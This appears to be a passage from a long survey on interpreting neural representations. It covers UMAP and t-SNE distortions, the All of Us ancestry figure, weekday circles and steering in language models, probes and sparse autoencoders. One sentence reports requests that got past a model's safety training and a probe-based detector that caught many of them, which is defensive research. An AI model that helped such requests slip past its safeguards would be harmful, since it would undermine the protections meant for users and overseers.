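- They fitted UMAP to a set of cells and then used it to place evenly scattered points. The points took on a shape similar to that of the cells.
- They compared embryos grown inside and outside the uterus. Some populations of cells seemed to exist in only one of the two conditions, then disappeared when they changed the number of neighbours.

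The pictures are also weaker evidence for cell types than they seem. Common software builds one graph of nearest neighbours and passes it to both the clustering algorithm and UMAP. If each cluster appears as a separate group of points in the picture, the two results agree partly because they share the same input. The prediction test should rule out this circular reasoning.

### The elephant

Chari and Pachter trained an autoencoder, which they named Picasso, to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while preserving the distances between cells. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and it preserved the spread within each type better. Since the elephant shape has no biological meaning, a picture can score this well on these measures even if its shape is arbitrary.

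Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. They also measured how well the plots preserved neighbours and clusters in the same three datasets. Guessing a cell's type from its ten nearest dots was right more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% of the time with the elephant or a two-dimensional PCA plot. t-SNE and UMAP kept 15 to 40% of each cell's original neighbours, while the other two kept less than 5%.

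Both sides found that most of the exact neighbours are lost. But in t-SNE and UMAP, the cells that replace them are usually of the same type, which the distance measures could not detect. The elephant shows that these pictures preserve distances poorly, but it doesn't show that their clusters are arbitrary.

The original studies had used clustering to define the cell types, which could favour methods that produce clear clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells whose true types they knew. t-SNE and UMAP again separated the types, but the elephant-shaped embedding and PCA did not.

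They also calculated the silhouette coefficient, which is high when classes are compact and far apart. It was much higher in the t-SNE and UMAP pictures than in the gene data. Lause and colleagues suggest that distances across thousands of genes are not worth preserving, because they tend to hide the clusters. The example with the extra axes partly supports this. If we think of those axes as measurement noise, t-SNE removes noise that affects all distances equally and recovers the groups underneath. Because t-SNE removes this noise, the picture doesn't show how much there was, and it makes the groups look more distinct than they are in the data.

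Chari and Pachter found that a cell's neighbours in the plane predicted its label less well than its neighbours in higher dimensions, but Lause and colleagues found that neighbours in the plane did as well or better. The two tests used partly different datasets and different numbers of neighbours (50 and 10), which may explain the disagreement.

Neither side would measure distances on the picture or use its coordinates for further calculations. Lause and colleagues accept using it to form hypotheses, for example that a group of cells is separate, that two clusters are related or that some cells are outliers, as long as researchers check them in the original data. They also use it to spot problems with data quality. Chari and Pachter reject even this exploratory use, because a viewer can't tell which features are distortions. They would treat the picture as a cartoon to draw after the analysis,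 and they prefer to calculate quantities such as the similarity of two cell types directly. In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) considers UMAP useful for exploration but objects that biologists often overuse and misinterpret it.

Lause and colleagues' position seems better supported for clusters. Their simulation shows that islands can match real types, so they are worth following up. But an unfamiliar island could be a piece of a broken sheet, and the only way to tell is to check the original data.

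*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (2026) presents a software package meant to make it easier to check how a picture distorts distances. The paper lists exaggerated differences between clusters, lost variation in density and false paths of cell development as known problems. Another option is to look for clusters in more than two dimensions. *Topological stratification of continuous genetic variation in large biobanks* (2026) uses UMAP to reduce genetic data to three to five dimensions before clustering, because the extra dimensions preserve neighbourhoods better. According to the paper, this should reduce the distortions but not remove them. The paper also provides PCA plots of the results.

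### The All of Us figure

In February 2024, a UMAP picture of human genomes caused a public dispute. It appeared in *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (2024), which described 245,388 genomes. All of Us is a US research programme that aims to collect health data from at least a million people, many from groups that medical research has neglected. The picture had a colour for each self-described race, and several colours formed large blobs.

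The programme determined ancestry with a classifier trained on 16 principal components of a separate set of genomes, not from the blobs, and another part of the figure showed each person's ancestry as a mixture. But the blobs caught people's attention. *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race* (Kozlov, 2024) reports the geneticist Ewan Birney's worry that many people would see the figure as evidence that race and ethnicity are closely aligned with genetics. Alexander Bick, a co-author of the paper, acknowledged that the figure "fell short of our intended goal". According to Nature's newsletter, he also said that the data show the opposite of distinct racial groups. That April, Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) reported that people were sharing a UMAP figure online to support claims about "genetic racial groups".

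In *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues (2025) analysed 230,016 unrelated participants without UMAP. They point out that mixing between populations is a linear process. If a population gets a quarter of its ancestry from A and the rest from B, its average frequency for each genetic variant lies three-quarters of the way from A's to B's. PCA is linear too, so the population's average position on a PCA plot also lies three-quarters of the way from A to B. UMAP is not linear and can split a continuous line of people into separate clusters.

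On the PCA plots, people who identified with the same race or ethnicity formed gradients rather than discrete clusters. Black or African American participants fell along a line between African and European ancestry. Hispanic or Latino participants filled nearly the whole triangle between African, European and Native American ancestry. Gouveia and colleagues acknowledge that PCA also depends on who is in the sample.

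They also found that 93.4% of the genetic variation was within racial and ethnic groups. This alone doesn't rule out separate clusters, because small average differences in many variants can add up. The gradients are more direct evidence against them. Live Science's *People's racial and ethnic identities don't reflect their genetic ancestry* describes the findings as countering the 2024 paper, but Bick's comments suggest that the two teams disagree more about how to depict the genetics than about the genetics itself.

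Even a well-supported cluster of genomes may include people who are genetically very different. The method in *Topological stratification* builds clusters by linking close neighbours, which can produce a long chain. Each person resembles the next, but people at opposite ends may differ as much as members of two separate ancestral populations. A label for such a cluster would then describe how its members are linked rather than something they all have in common.

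### Pictures of latent codes

AI researchers make similar pictures of what networks have learned. For *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) collected latent codes from 1,697 trained image models, using eight standard sets of images. They used t-SNE to reduce one model's 2,048-number codes to two dimensions. Flowers from two image collections landed in one area, large mammals from several collections in another, and vehicles from several collections in a third. *SEMASIA* describes the clusters as compact and interprets their centres as prototypes of concepts.

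Pandolfo and colleagues also reduced the codes to six dimensions with UMAP. One axis separated cats and their relatives from dogs and bears, and another separated dogs from bears. The researchers conclude that the model organizes concepts in a hierarchy.

These conclusions may well be right, but in the main text they are based on the pictures. t-SNE makes even a loose group look compact, and UMAP's directions are not directions in the original codes. For the flowers, a direct check would be to count, for each flower in one collection, how many of its nearest neighbours in all 2,048 dimensions are flowers from the other.

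Pandolfo and colleagues used the original codes for their other analyses. A simple linear map translated codes between models more accurately than two alternatives. They also compared how widely the codes spread with how well a linear probe could read the image classes. Both measures were higher for larger models and increased with training on altered copies of images. But training on a richer collection of images spread the codes more widely and lowered the probe scores. We therefore can't infer from the spread of a model's codes how easily a probe can read their classes.

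*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) recorded the outputs of two components in each layer of the language models GPT-2 and LLaMa while the models processed old books. The attention component moves information between words, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each word's code separately. In PCA and UMAP pictures, attention outputs and MLP outputs occupied different regions.

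The PCA plots are stronger evidence than the UMAP pictures. PCA projects the codes onto a plane, which can bring distant points together but can't move any two points farther apart. So a gap between two groups on a PCA plot also exists in the full space, although it may be small compared with the spread in other directions. But the study averaged the outputs over many passages before plotting them, so the PCA plots don't show whether individual outputs are separate.

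The UMAP pictures show individual outputs, and the separation appeared every time the researchers reran UMAP. It was therefore not a fluke of one run, but every run could still exaggerate the gaps. The study reports no measure of the separation in the original space.

It did check some other claims there. For example, it measured the length of the codes in all their dimensions and found that the first word in a passage usually has an exceptionally long code. It also examined a few LLaMa outputs that UMAP drew far from all the others. One was an MLP's output for a full stop in a recipe, and another was an attention output for a vertical bar in a different passage. Their dots were almost on top of each other, but the cosine similarity of their codes was only about 0.08, so the codes were nearly perpendicular.

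## Curves and regions inside language models: does the model use the position?

A plot of a language model's codes can show that two groups lie apart, but we need the use test to learn whether the model depends on their positions.

### A running sum for every word

A language model has a code for each word in the text, and every layer adds something to it. If x is the code that enters a layer, the code that leaves it is

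x + a(x) + m(x + a(x))

where a is the output of the attention component and m is the output of the MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. As *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) points out, its additive form means that we can treat a code as a combination of the outputs of all earlier components.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the running sum has 4,096 numbers. A concept may occupy only a few dimensions of this space, usually directions that mix many of the 4,096 numbers. Two codes for "Monday" from different sentences can therefore be far apart overall and still match in the two dimensions that record the day. We have to find the dimensions in which a concept has a region before we can ask how large that region is.

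Broad topics seem to need few dimensions. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) examined 11 language models on texts from six scientific topics. The topics lay in low-dimensional subspaces, where flat boundaries could separate them, and the separation became clearer in deeper layers. The low dimension matters because in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 4,000 points into two groups, even if we assign the groups at random.

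The separation also became clearer when the prompt called for structured reasoning about the same subject matter, so position depends on the task as well as the topic. Saglam and colleagues trained a small network to recognize malicious requests from the final layer's codes, and it caught many that had got past the model's own safety training. This shows that a detector can use the positions, but it doesn't show whether the language model does.

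### The circle of weekdays

The best-studied shape inside a language model is a circle of weekdays. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found it with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each code as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Their search had three steps:

1. Group the dictionary vectors that point in similar directions.
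2. Rebuild the model's codes using only the vectors from one group.
3. Plot the rebuilt codes along their principal components and look for shapes.

In GPT-2, the weekdays lay in order around a circle in one group of features. The months and the years of the 20th century did the same in other groups. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly the concept was active.

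Engels and colleagues also tested whether such a shape is a single two-dimensional feature or two separate features plotted together. One of their measures is the lowest mutual information between the two axes at any rotation. On a circle, the mutual information stays well above zero at every angle, since a point at the far right can't also be at the top. They combined this with a measure of how often the codes collapse onto a line, and ranked 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by the result. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

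If the days of the week lie on a circle, a simple rotation can answer "What day is three days after Friday?" With Monday at 0 degrees and each following day another 51.4 degrees around, Friday is at 205.7 degrees. Moving three days ahead adds 154.3 degrees, which gives 360 degrees, or Monday. Small networks trained only on sums that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, do use circles this way.

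Engels and colleagues asked three models all 49 questions that combine a weekday with a number of days from one to seven, and all 144 that combine a month with a number of months from one to twelve.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would get about 7 weekdays and 12 months right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't answer the questions.

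For the other two models, the researchers tested whether the circle affects the answer. They found the plane in which the codes for the starting day form a circle. To change Friday to Tuesday, for example, they moved the code to Tuesday's point on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the questions. The circle was then the only part of that code that could still identify the day.

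In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire code with one from a question about Tuesday. In layer 8 of Mistral, the answer that fitted the new day scored 2.58 higher on average than the original answer, which makes it about 13 times as likely. With the circle from the sparse autoencoder, the gap was 2.01, which makes it about 7 times as likely. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

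### Rotation or ordinary addition?

These interventions are good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle, but they don't establish how the models then compute the answer. If a model converted Friday's position into the number 5 and did ordinary arithmetic, moving the code to Tuesday's position would change the answer in the same way.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. If Monday counts as 1, "three days after Friday" becomes 5 + 3 = 8, which converts to Monday.

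They first searched for small subspaces that hold the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. If a subspace holds one of these, swapping its contents between two questions should change the output predictably. At the last word of the question, the starting month and the number to add were both available just before the MLP in layer 18, and the answer was available soon after it. But they could not reliably find the circle for the answer at that word until layers 22 to 25, which is too late for the model to have computed the answer by rotating around it.

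The researchers then swapped codes between tasks. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Such swaps produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Copying in reverse, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, made the model output 14. This worked more than 60% of the time, counting outputs of 114 as successes.

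The model represents sums differently even when they lead to the same month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying the model's code for each sum into an addition problem led to different numbers. On some questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October" (a sum of 30), the copied code still often gave the correct sum, so the mistake must have come from converting the sum to a month.

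The addition does involve circles, but these circles represent numbers. One repeats every ten numbers, so 4, 14 and 24 share a position. Another repeats every two, which separates odd numbers from even ones. Most of this computation happens in 28 neurons in layer 18. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in that layer lowered it only to 86%.

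The weekday circle passes the use test as a record of the starting day, but Llama does not appear to count forward by rotating it, which was the most natural guess. This result is a reason for caution about inferring a model's method from the shape of its representations. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forward, so another model might still rotate the circle.

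### Following the curve or cutting across it

Steering a language model usually means moving a code in a straight line from one concept towards another. When the concepts lie on a circle, this line passes through regions where codes don't normally lie. For example, if the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day.

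Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared such lines with paths along a curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged the codes of all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved codes along the curve or along a straight line and recorded the probabilities the model gave each answer. The table shows how far these were from the model's normal probabilities, so lower is better.

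| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, it tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day.

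The curve has an advantage because it passes through the average codes for Tuesday and Wednesday and the line doesn't. A path made of short straight lines between neighbouring days would have been a stronger comparison. But Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a normal sequence of outputs and searched for codes that would produce it. For weekdays, the codes they found followed the fitted curve much more closely than a straight line did (an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42).

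Distance along the curve also had a fairly clear meaning. In the case of ages, it had a 0.999 correlation with the distance between the model's outputs, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distance. Syrota and colleagues likewise measure a path by how much the decoded output changes along it.

### Stable regions

Some points on the weekday circle may have no meaning, even though steering along it is smooth. The point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, for example, may not mean Monday night. One reason for doubt is that *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found regions in the space of codes where small movements barely change the output, separated by borders where a small movement can change it a lot. The regions appear during training, and their borders sharpen with more training and in larger models.

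A stable region is a better candidate for a unit of meaning than a patch on a map, because the model's behaviour determines the region's borders. Janiak and colleagues report that similar prompts land in the same region and lead to similar predictions for the next word, which suggests that the borders follow differences of meaning. But the borders are where predictions change, and prompts with different meanings can lead to the same prediction. For example, "The Louvre is in" and "The capital of France is" should both lead to "Paris".

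Weekdays allow a more precise test because we know where the borders between days should be. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved codes around the weekday circle at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," and measured the effect at layer 28, close to the output. The same movement had little effect near each day and a much larger effect between days. The model used the circle more as seven separate states than as a continuous scale.

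A map of the surrounding plane showed the seven stable regions extending inward and outward from the circle like the spokes of a wheel. The region for Monday therefore reaches well beyond the points near the average Monday. Its angular width matters for the model's behavior, while its area depends on how far out we choose to draw it.

This seems to conflict with the smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues found, but they moved codes at layer 28, where a change feeds almost directly into the output probabilities. After a change at layer 2, the later layers can still pull intermediate positions towards one day or another.

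Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything that might fall in the gaps between days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's code slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. In Llama, clock times shifted the code in the same way, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

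Gupta and colleagues intervened on a model as it completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the code for "Wednesday" halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model stores the time of day with the weekday, but in dimensions outside that plane.

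Uncertainty about the day also left the gaps between spokes empty. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the code stayed on one day's spoke and moved towards the centre as the two days became equally likely.

In ordinary text, the position of a day's code also depends on the words before it. In thousands of web excerpts that ended in a weekday, codes for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, not much less than the distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues swapped each of the seven days into every excerpt and subtracted each excerpt's average code from its seven codes. The scatter fell to 0.23, and the days formed seven clear clusters. The earlier words had moved the whole circle without turning it. We can therefore read the day reliably only from its position relative to where the other days would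 be in the same excerpt.

We might expect seven separate states for a concept with seven values and a word for each. Part of the effect also came from the model's scores for the weekday words themselves, although a weaker effect remained when the researchers excluded those scores. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether continuous concepts such as colour behave the same way.

The space between codes may represent more when the quantity itself is continuous. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, so that it had to infer the distribution's mean and spread to predict the next number. The model's codes for these estimates lay on curved manifolds and moved along them as it read more numbers. Pushing the codes in a straight line to change one estimate also changed the other, but moving them along the manifold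 avoided this.

In this experiment, a point between the codes for two means can stand for a mean between them, and we can check this by giving the model numbers with that mean. "Belief" here refers only to the estimate implied by the model's predictions. A list of numbers is much simpler than most of what people write about.

### Testing a line against a circle

Someone who expects a circle can easily find one in a plot. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) instead compares several possible shapes. Each shape implies different distances between dates. For example, New Year's Eve and New Year's Day are as far apart as possible on a line from January to December, very close together on a circle, and at the same point if the codes form one cluster per season.

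Their method fits a linear projection of the codes, usually to three dimensions, to make the distances match those of the proposed shape as closely as possible. It then measures the remaining mismatch, called stress, on examples not used to fit the projection. For two dates a fraction δ of a year apart, the straight-line distance between their points on a unit circle is 2 sin(πδ).

The prompts described three people and asked a question about them, such as who was born first. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The score is minus the logarithm of the stress, so higher is better.

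| What the question was about | Best shape | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which date came first | circle | 2.50 | 81% |
| Which date was in a given season | clusters | 7.03 | 74% |
| Who was oldest, from historical events | semicircle | 2.19 | 49% |
| Who does something more often | logarithmic line | 3.73 | 46% |
| Which clock time was most recent | circle | 1.28 | 30% |

The best shape was mostly the same in models from three companies, but it depended on the question. With the same sentences about birthdays in the prompt, the codes at the end of the prompt formed a circle if the question was about order and clusters if it was about seasons. The position of a date can therefore mean "16 May" in one prompt and just "spring" in another.

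The method does not find shapes everywhere. When Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels for a task about durations, the scores fell from 2.2–2.6 to about 0.5. But with the real labels, several shapes often scored nearly as well as the best one, and the true shape might not have been among those tested.

To test whether the model uses these subspaces, they added noise to the code of each date in the first layer. Noise in two dimensions of the subspace made the model less accurate, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is strong evidence that the subspace stores the dates, but not that their circular arrangement matters, because the noise destroys both the dates and the arrangement.

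A clear shape also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The circle for dates in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 2.48, almost as good as in the smaller Llama 3.2, but the model answered only 39% of the date questions correctly.

### A map of emotions

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how energetic they are), which resemble two of the scales that emerged from people's ratings of words. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* compares a human valence-arousal map with a map of emotions from Llama 3.1 8B. After each sentence of a short story, the researchers asked the model to rate the story so far for surprise, disgust, anger, happiness, sadness and fear. They used the ratings to find an average code for each emotion, and a UMAP plot of the six averages resembled the human map.

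They also recorded codes while the model read stories, without asking it about emotions. The codes moved from one part of the manifold to another as a story's mood changed.

The resemblance is plausible, since the model learned from text written by people. But six points are weak evidence for two specific axes, especially in a UMAP plot. Correlating human ratings with distances among the original codes would be a better test. To test whether the map affects what the model writes, one could move a code towards higher arousal and check whether the story becomes more energetic but no more or less pleasant.

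### Circles from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace these shapes to how often words appear together, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. In Wikipedia, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how many months apart they are. The researchers prove that word vectors trained on counts with this symmetry vary as sines and cosines of the time of year.

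A small invented example shows why. Let the association between two words measure how much more often than chance they appear together. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. We need vectors whose dot products reproduce these numbers, and the following ones do:

- spring: (0.71, 0, 0.71)
- summer: (0, 0.71, 0.71)
- autumn: (−0.71, 0, 0.71)
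- winter: (0, −0.71, 0.71)

The last number is the same for all four seasons, and the other two place them in order around a circle. The circle is an efficient way to record which seasons appear together, and nothing in the example involves calculating with them. Historical years don't wrap around, so by the same reasoning they form an open curve.

When Karkada and colleagues removed every count of two months appearing near each other, vectors with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in order around a circle. Words such as "ski" and "beach" were enough to recover the order, because they appear more often with some months than with others. The researchers left "May" out of their plot, presumably because it is also a common verb.

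These results explain how GPT-2 can have a circle of weekdays and still fail at questions about them. They also support Thornton's objection that a network's categories may come from its text. But the text isn't arbitrary. People ski in winter and write about it then, so the circle of months reflects the actual year, even in a model that never calculates with it.

### Important features that take up little room

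Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether how widely a feature separates codes shows how much it matters to the network. They used features that mattered equally by design. They trained small networks to give two answers about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy answer was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even.

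The networks learned to give both answers with perfect accuracy on new lists, so both features had to be present in their codes. But the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the layer just before the output. In a plot of the first two principal components, the codes formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature made almost no visible difference, so someone looking only at the plot would miss it.

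This can happen in a code of two numbers, where the first is 3 or −3 depending on the easy feature and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. If all four combinations are equally common, the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance and the hard feature for 10%. Yet the code carries exactly 1 bit about each feature, and the next layer can recover both perfectly.

Nearest neighbours mislead here, as in the earlier example of a hundred-number code. The code (3, 1) is closest to (3, −1), which has the opposite value of the hard feature.

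The order of learning explains part of the imbalance. When Lampinen and colleagues taught the networks the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more variance. They found similar biases in larger networks for images and text, where features that were more common in the training data also tended to account for more variance. In transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, features that the network had to output earlier did too. The same feature can therefore account for very different amounts of variance in two networks that behave identically, depending on how they were trained.

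Lampinen and colleagues later warned in *Representation biases* (2025) that this also affects comparisons between systems. In the two-number code, a difference in the easy feature adds 36 to the squared distance between two inputs, while a difference in the hard feature adds only 4. If another network computed the same easy feature but a completely different hard one, the two networks' distances would still be strongly correlated.

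## Putting words to a model's codes: probes, sparse autoencoders and text decoders

The researchers who moved codes around the weekday circle already knew which concept they were looking for. More often, we have a code and want to describe it in words. The methods for doing this differ in where the words come from and in what counts as a good description. Each can produce a description that scores well but misrepresents the code.

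### Probes and control tasks

The words a probe assigns to a model's codes come from the person who labels its training examples, for instance with each word's part of speech. The probe is judged by its accuracy on new examples. But it can also reach high accuracy by learning the property from the labels. If it can identify the word "dog" from its code, it can memorize that "dog" is a noun, even if the model never grouped nouns together.

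Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, check for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn such tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang tried this with 45 parts of speech and codes from ELMo, a 2018 language model.

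| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units did nearly as well on the random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo arranges its codes. A similar probe, trained to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, was slightly more accurate on the random version of the task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

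Ranking layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify the word.

Selectivity on a control task is better understood as how much easier it is to extract the real property than an arbitrary one, not as a measure of how much information the codes contain. If a code identifies the word, it also determines the word's random tag, so the mutual information between codes and random tags is as high as it can be. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection. Its method, which probes a model through a prompt, reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although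 another test had suggested the opposite.

The right control for a probe depends on which shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a code from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would lead to the right answer. Codes from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing how early a code came. One control therefore shuffled the labels among codes from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

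The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the codes encode the property. Even then, the model may not use the property. For example, a probe can read phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer, but that layer seems not to use them.

### Concept activation regions

A linear probe assumes that a flat boundary separates the codes that have a property from those that lack it. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the codes with the property, is called a concept activation vector. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example in which no such direction exists. A classifier sorts photographs into tigers, zebras, lions and cows, and we want to find the concept "striped".

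Suppose the codes are (1, 1) for tigers, (−1, −1) for zebras, (1, −1) for lions and (−1, 1) for cows. Flat boundaries can separate the four animals, but no linear score w·h + b can be positive for the striped ones, tigers and zebras, and negative for lions and cows. The codes in each pair are opposites, so each pair's scores add up to 2b, and 2b would have to be both positive and negative.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. A researcher supplies N examples with stripes and N without. The concept density at a point h is

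ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, striped example) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, plain example)

where κ is a function that is larger for points that are closer together, such as exp(−d²) for points a distance d apart. With one example of each animal, the density is 0.48 at the tiger's code, −0.48 at the lion's and 0 in the middle of the square. The region for stripes is roughly where the density is positive. In practice, they fit a classifier that draws a similar boundary without comparing each new code with every example.

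This region has two separate parts, one around the tigers and one around the zebras, so it lacks the convexity that Gärdenfors expects of natural concepts. If κ depends only on distance, rotating or shifting the space doesn't change the region, but uneven stretching can. In the experiments, regions described the distribution of concepts more accurately than directions did.

A concept's score for a class is the fraction of the class's codes that lie in the concept's region. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs have codes in the region, the score is 0.9. These scores agreed better with human annotations than the scores from concept activation vectors did. But counting codes doesn't test whether the model uses the concept. The older method tests this to a small extent, by measuring whether moving a code slightly along the vector raises the probability of the class.

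The count can also be high for a concept that nobody would recognize. If each animal has its own tight cluster, we can draw a region around tigers and cows as easily as around tigers and zebras. Random groups of classes would therefore be a useful control task for concept regions.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept regions can find only properties that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder finds directions first, and researchers label them afterward. It approximates a code x as

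x̂ = b + h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

where each w is a vector in the dictionary, each h is the activity of that entry for this code, and b is constant. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the code has numbers. In a common version, the network keeps only the k most active entries and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out, nothing in this objective rewards entries that people can understand.

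O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts of papers in astrophysics and computer science. Each embedding had 1,536 numbers. One of their smaller dictionaries had 3,072 entries, of which 16 could be active at once. They labelled and scored each entry as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads the five abstracts that activate the entry most, along with some that don't activate it, and writes a label.
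2. GPT-4o-mini reads the label and six abstracts, three of which activate the entry, and states how confident it is that each one does.
3. The score is the correlation between its confidence and the correct answers.

The median score ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics and from 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science, depending on the dictionary. Smaller dictionaries with fewer active entries scored higher, probably because their entries stood for broader topics.

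A label can score well even if it describes a broad topic and the entry responds to something much narrower within it. In the dictionary with 3,072 entries, an average entry is active for only 0.52% of abstracts, but half of the abstracts in the test activate it. A label that fits 95% of the abstracts that activate an entry and 5% of those that don't would do very well in the test. In the whole collection, however, only about 9% of the abstracts that fit the label would activate the entry.

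The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues found that an entry in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. The embedding model is the same in both cases, so the list of concepts partly reflects the number of entries we chose.

They also edited searches by encoding a query, raising or lowering one entry, and decoding the result into a new embedding, which the search engine compared with the embeddings of papers. This resembles moving along one axis of a variational autoencoder, except that the entry already has a label to check the change against. The search engine compares positions, so the position affects the search results by design.

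An edit may change more than one attribute, as moving "winter" towards "beautiful" did. The dictionary has more vectors than the space has dimensions, so the vectors can't all be perpendicular to each other.

### Labels for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of labelling to networks with random weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on codes from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on codes from randomized versions of each model. As a control, they also ran the trained models with each word's vector replaced by new random noise every time the word appeared.

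For each sparse autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 entries. It then used each label to judge whether the words marked in passages were the ones that had activated the entry. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored more clearly below the trained ones.

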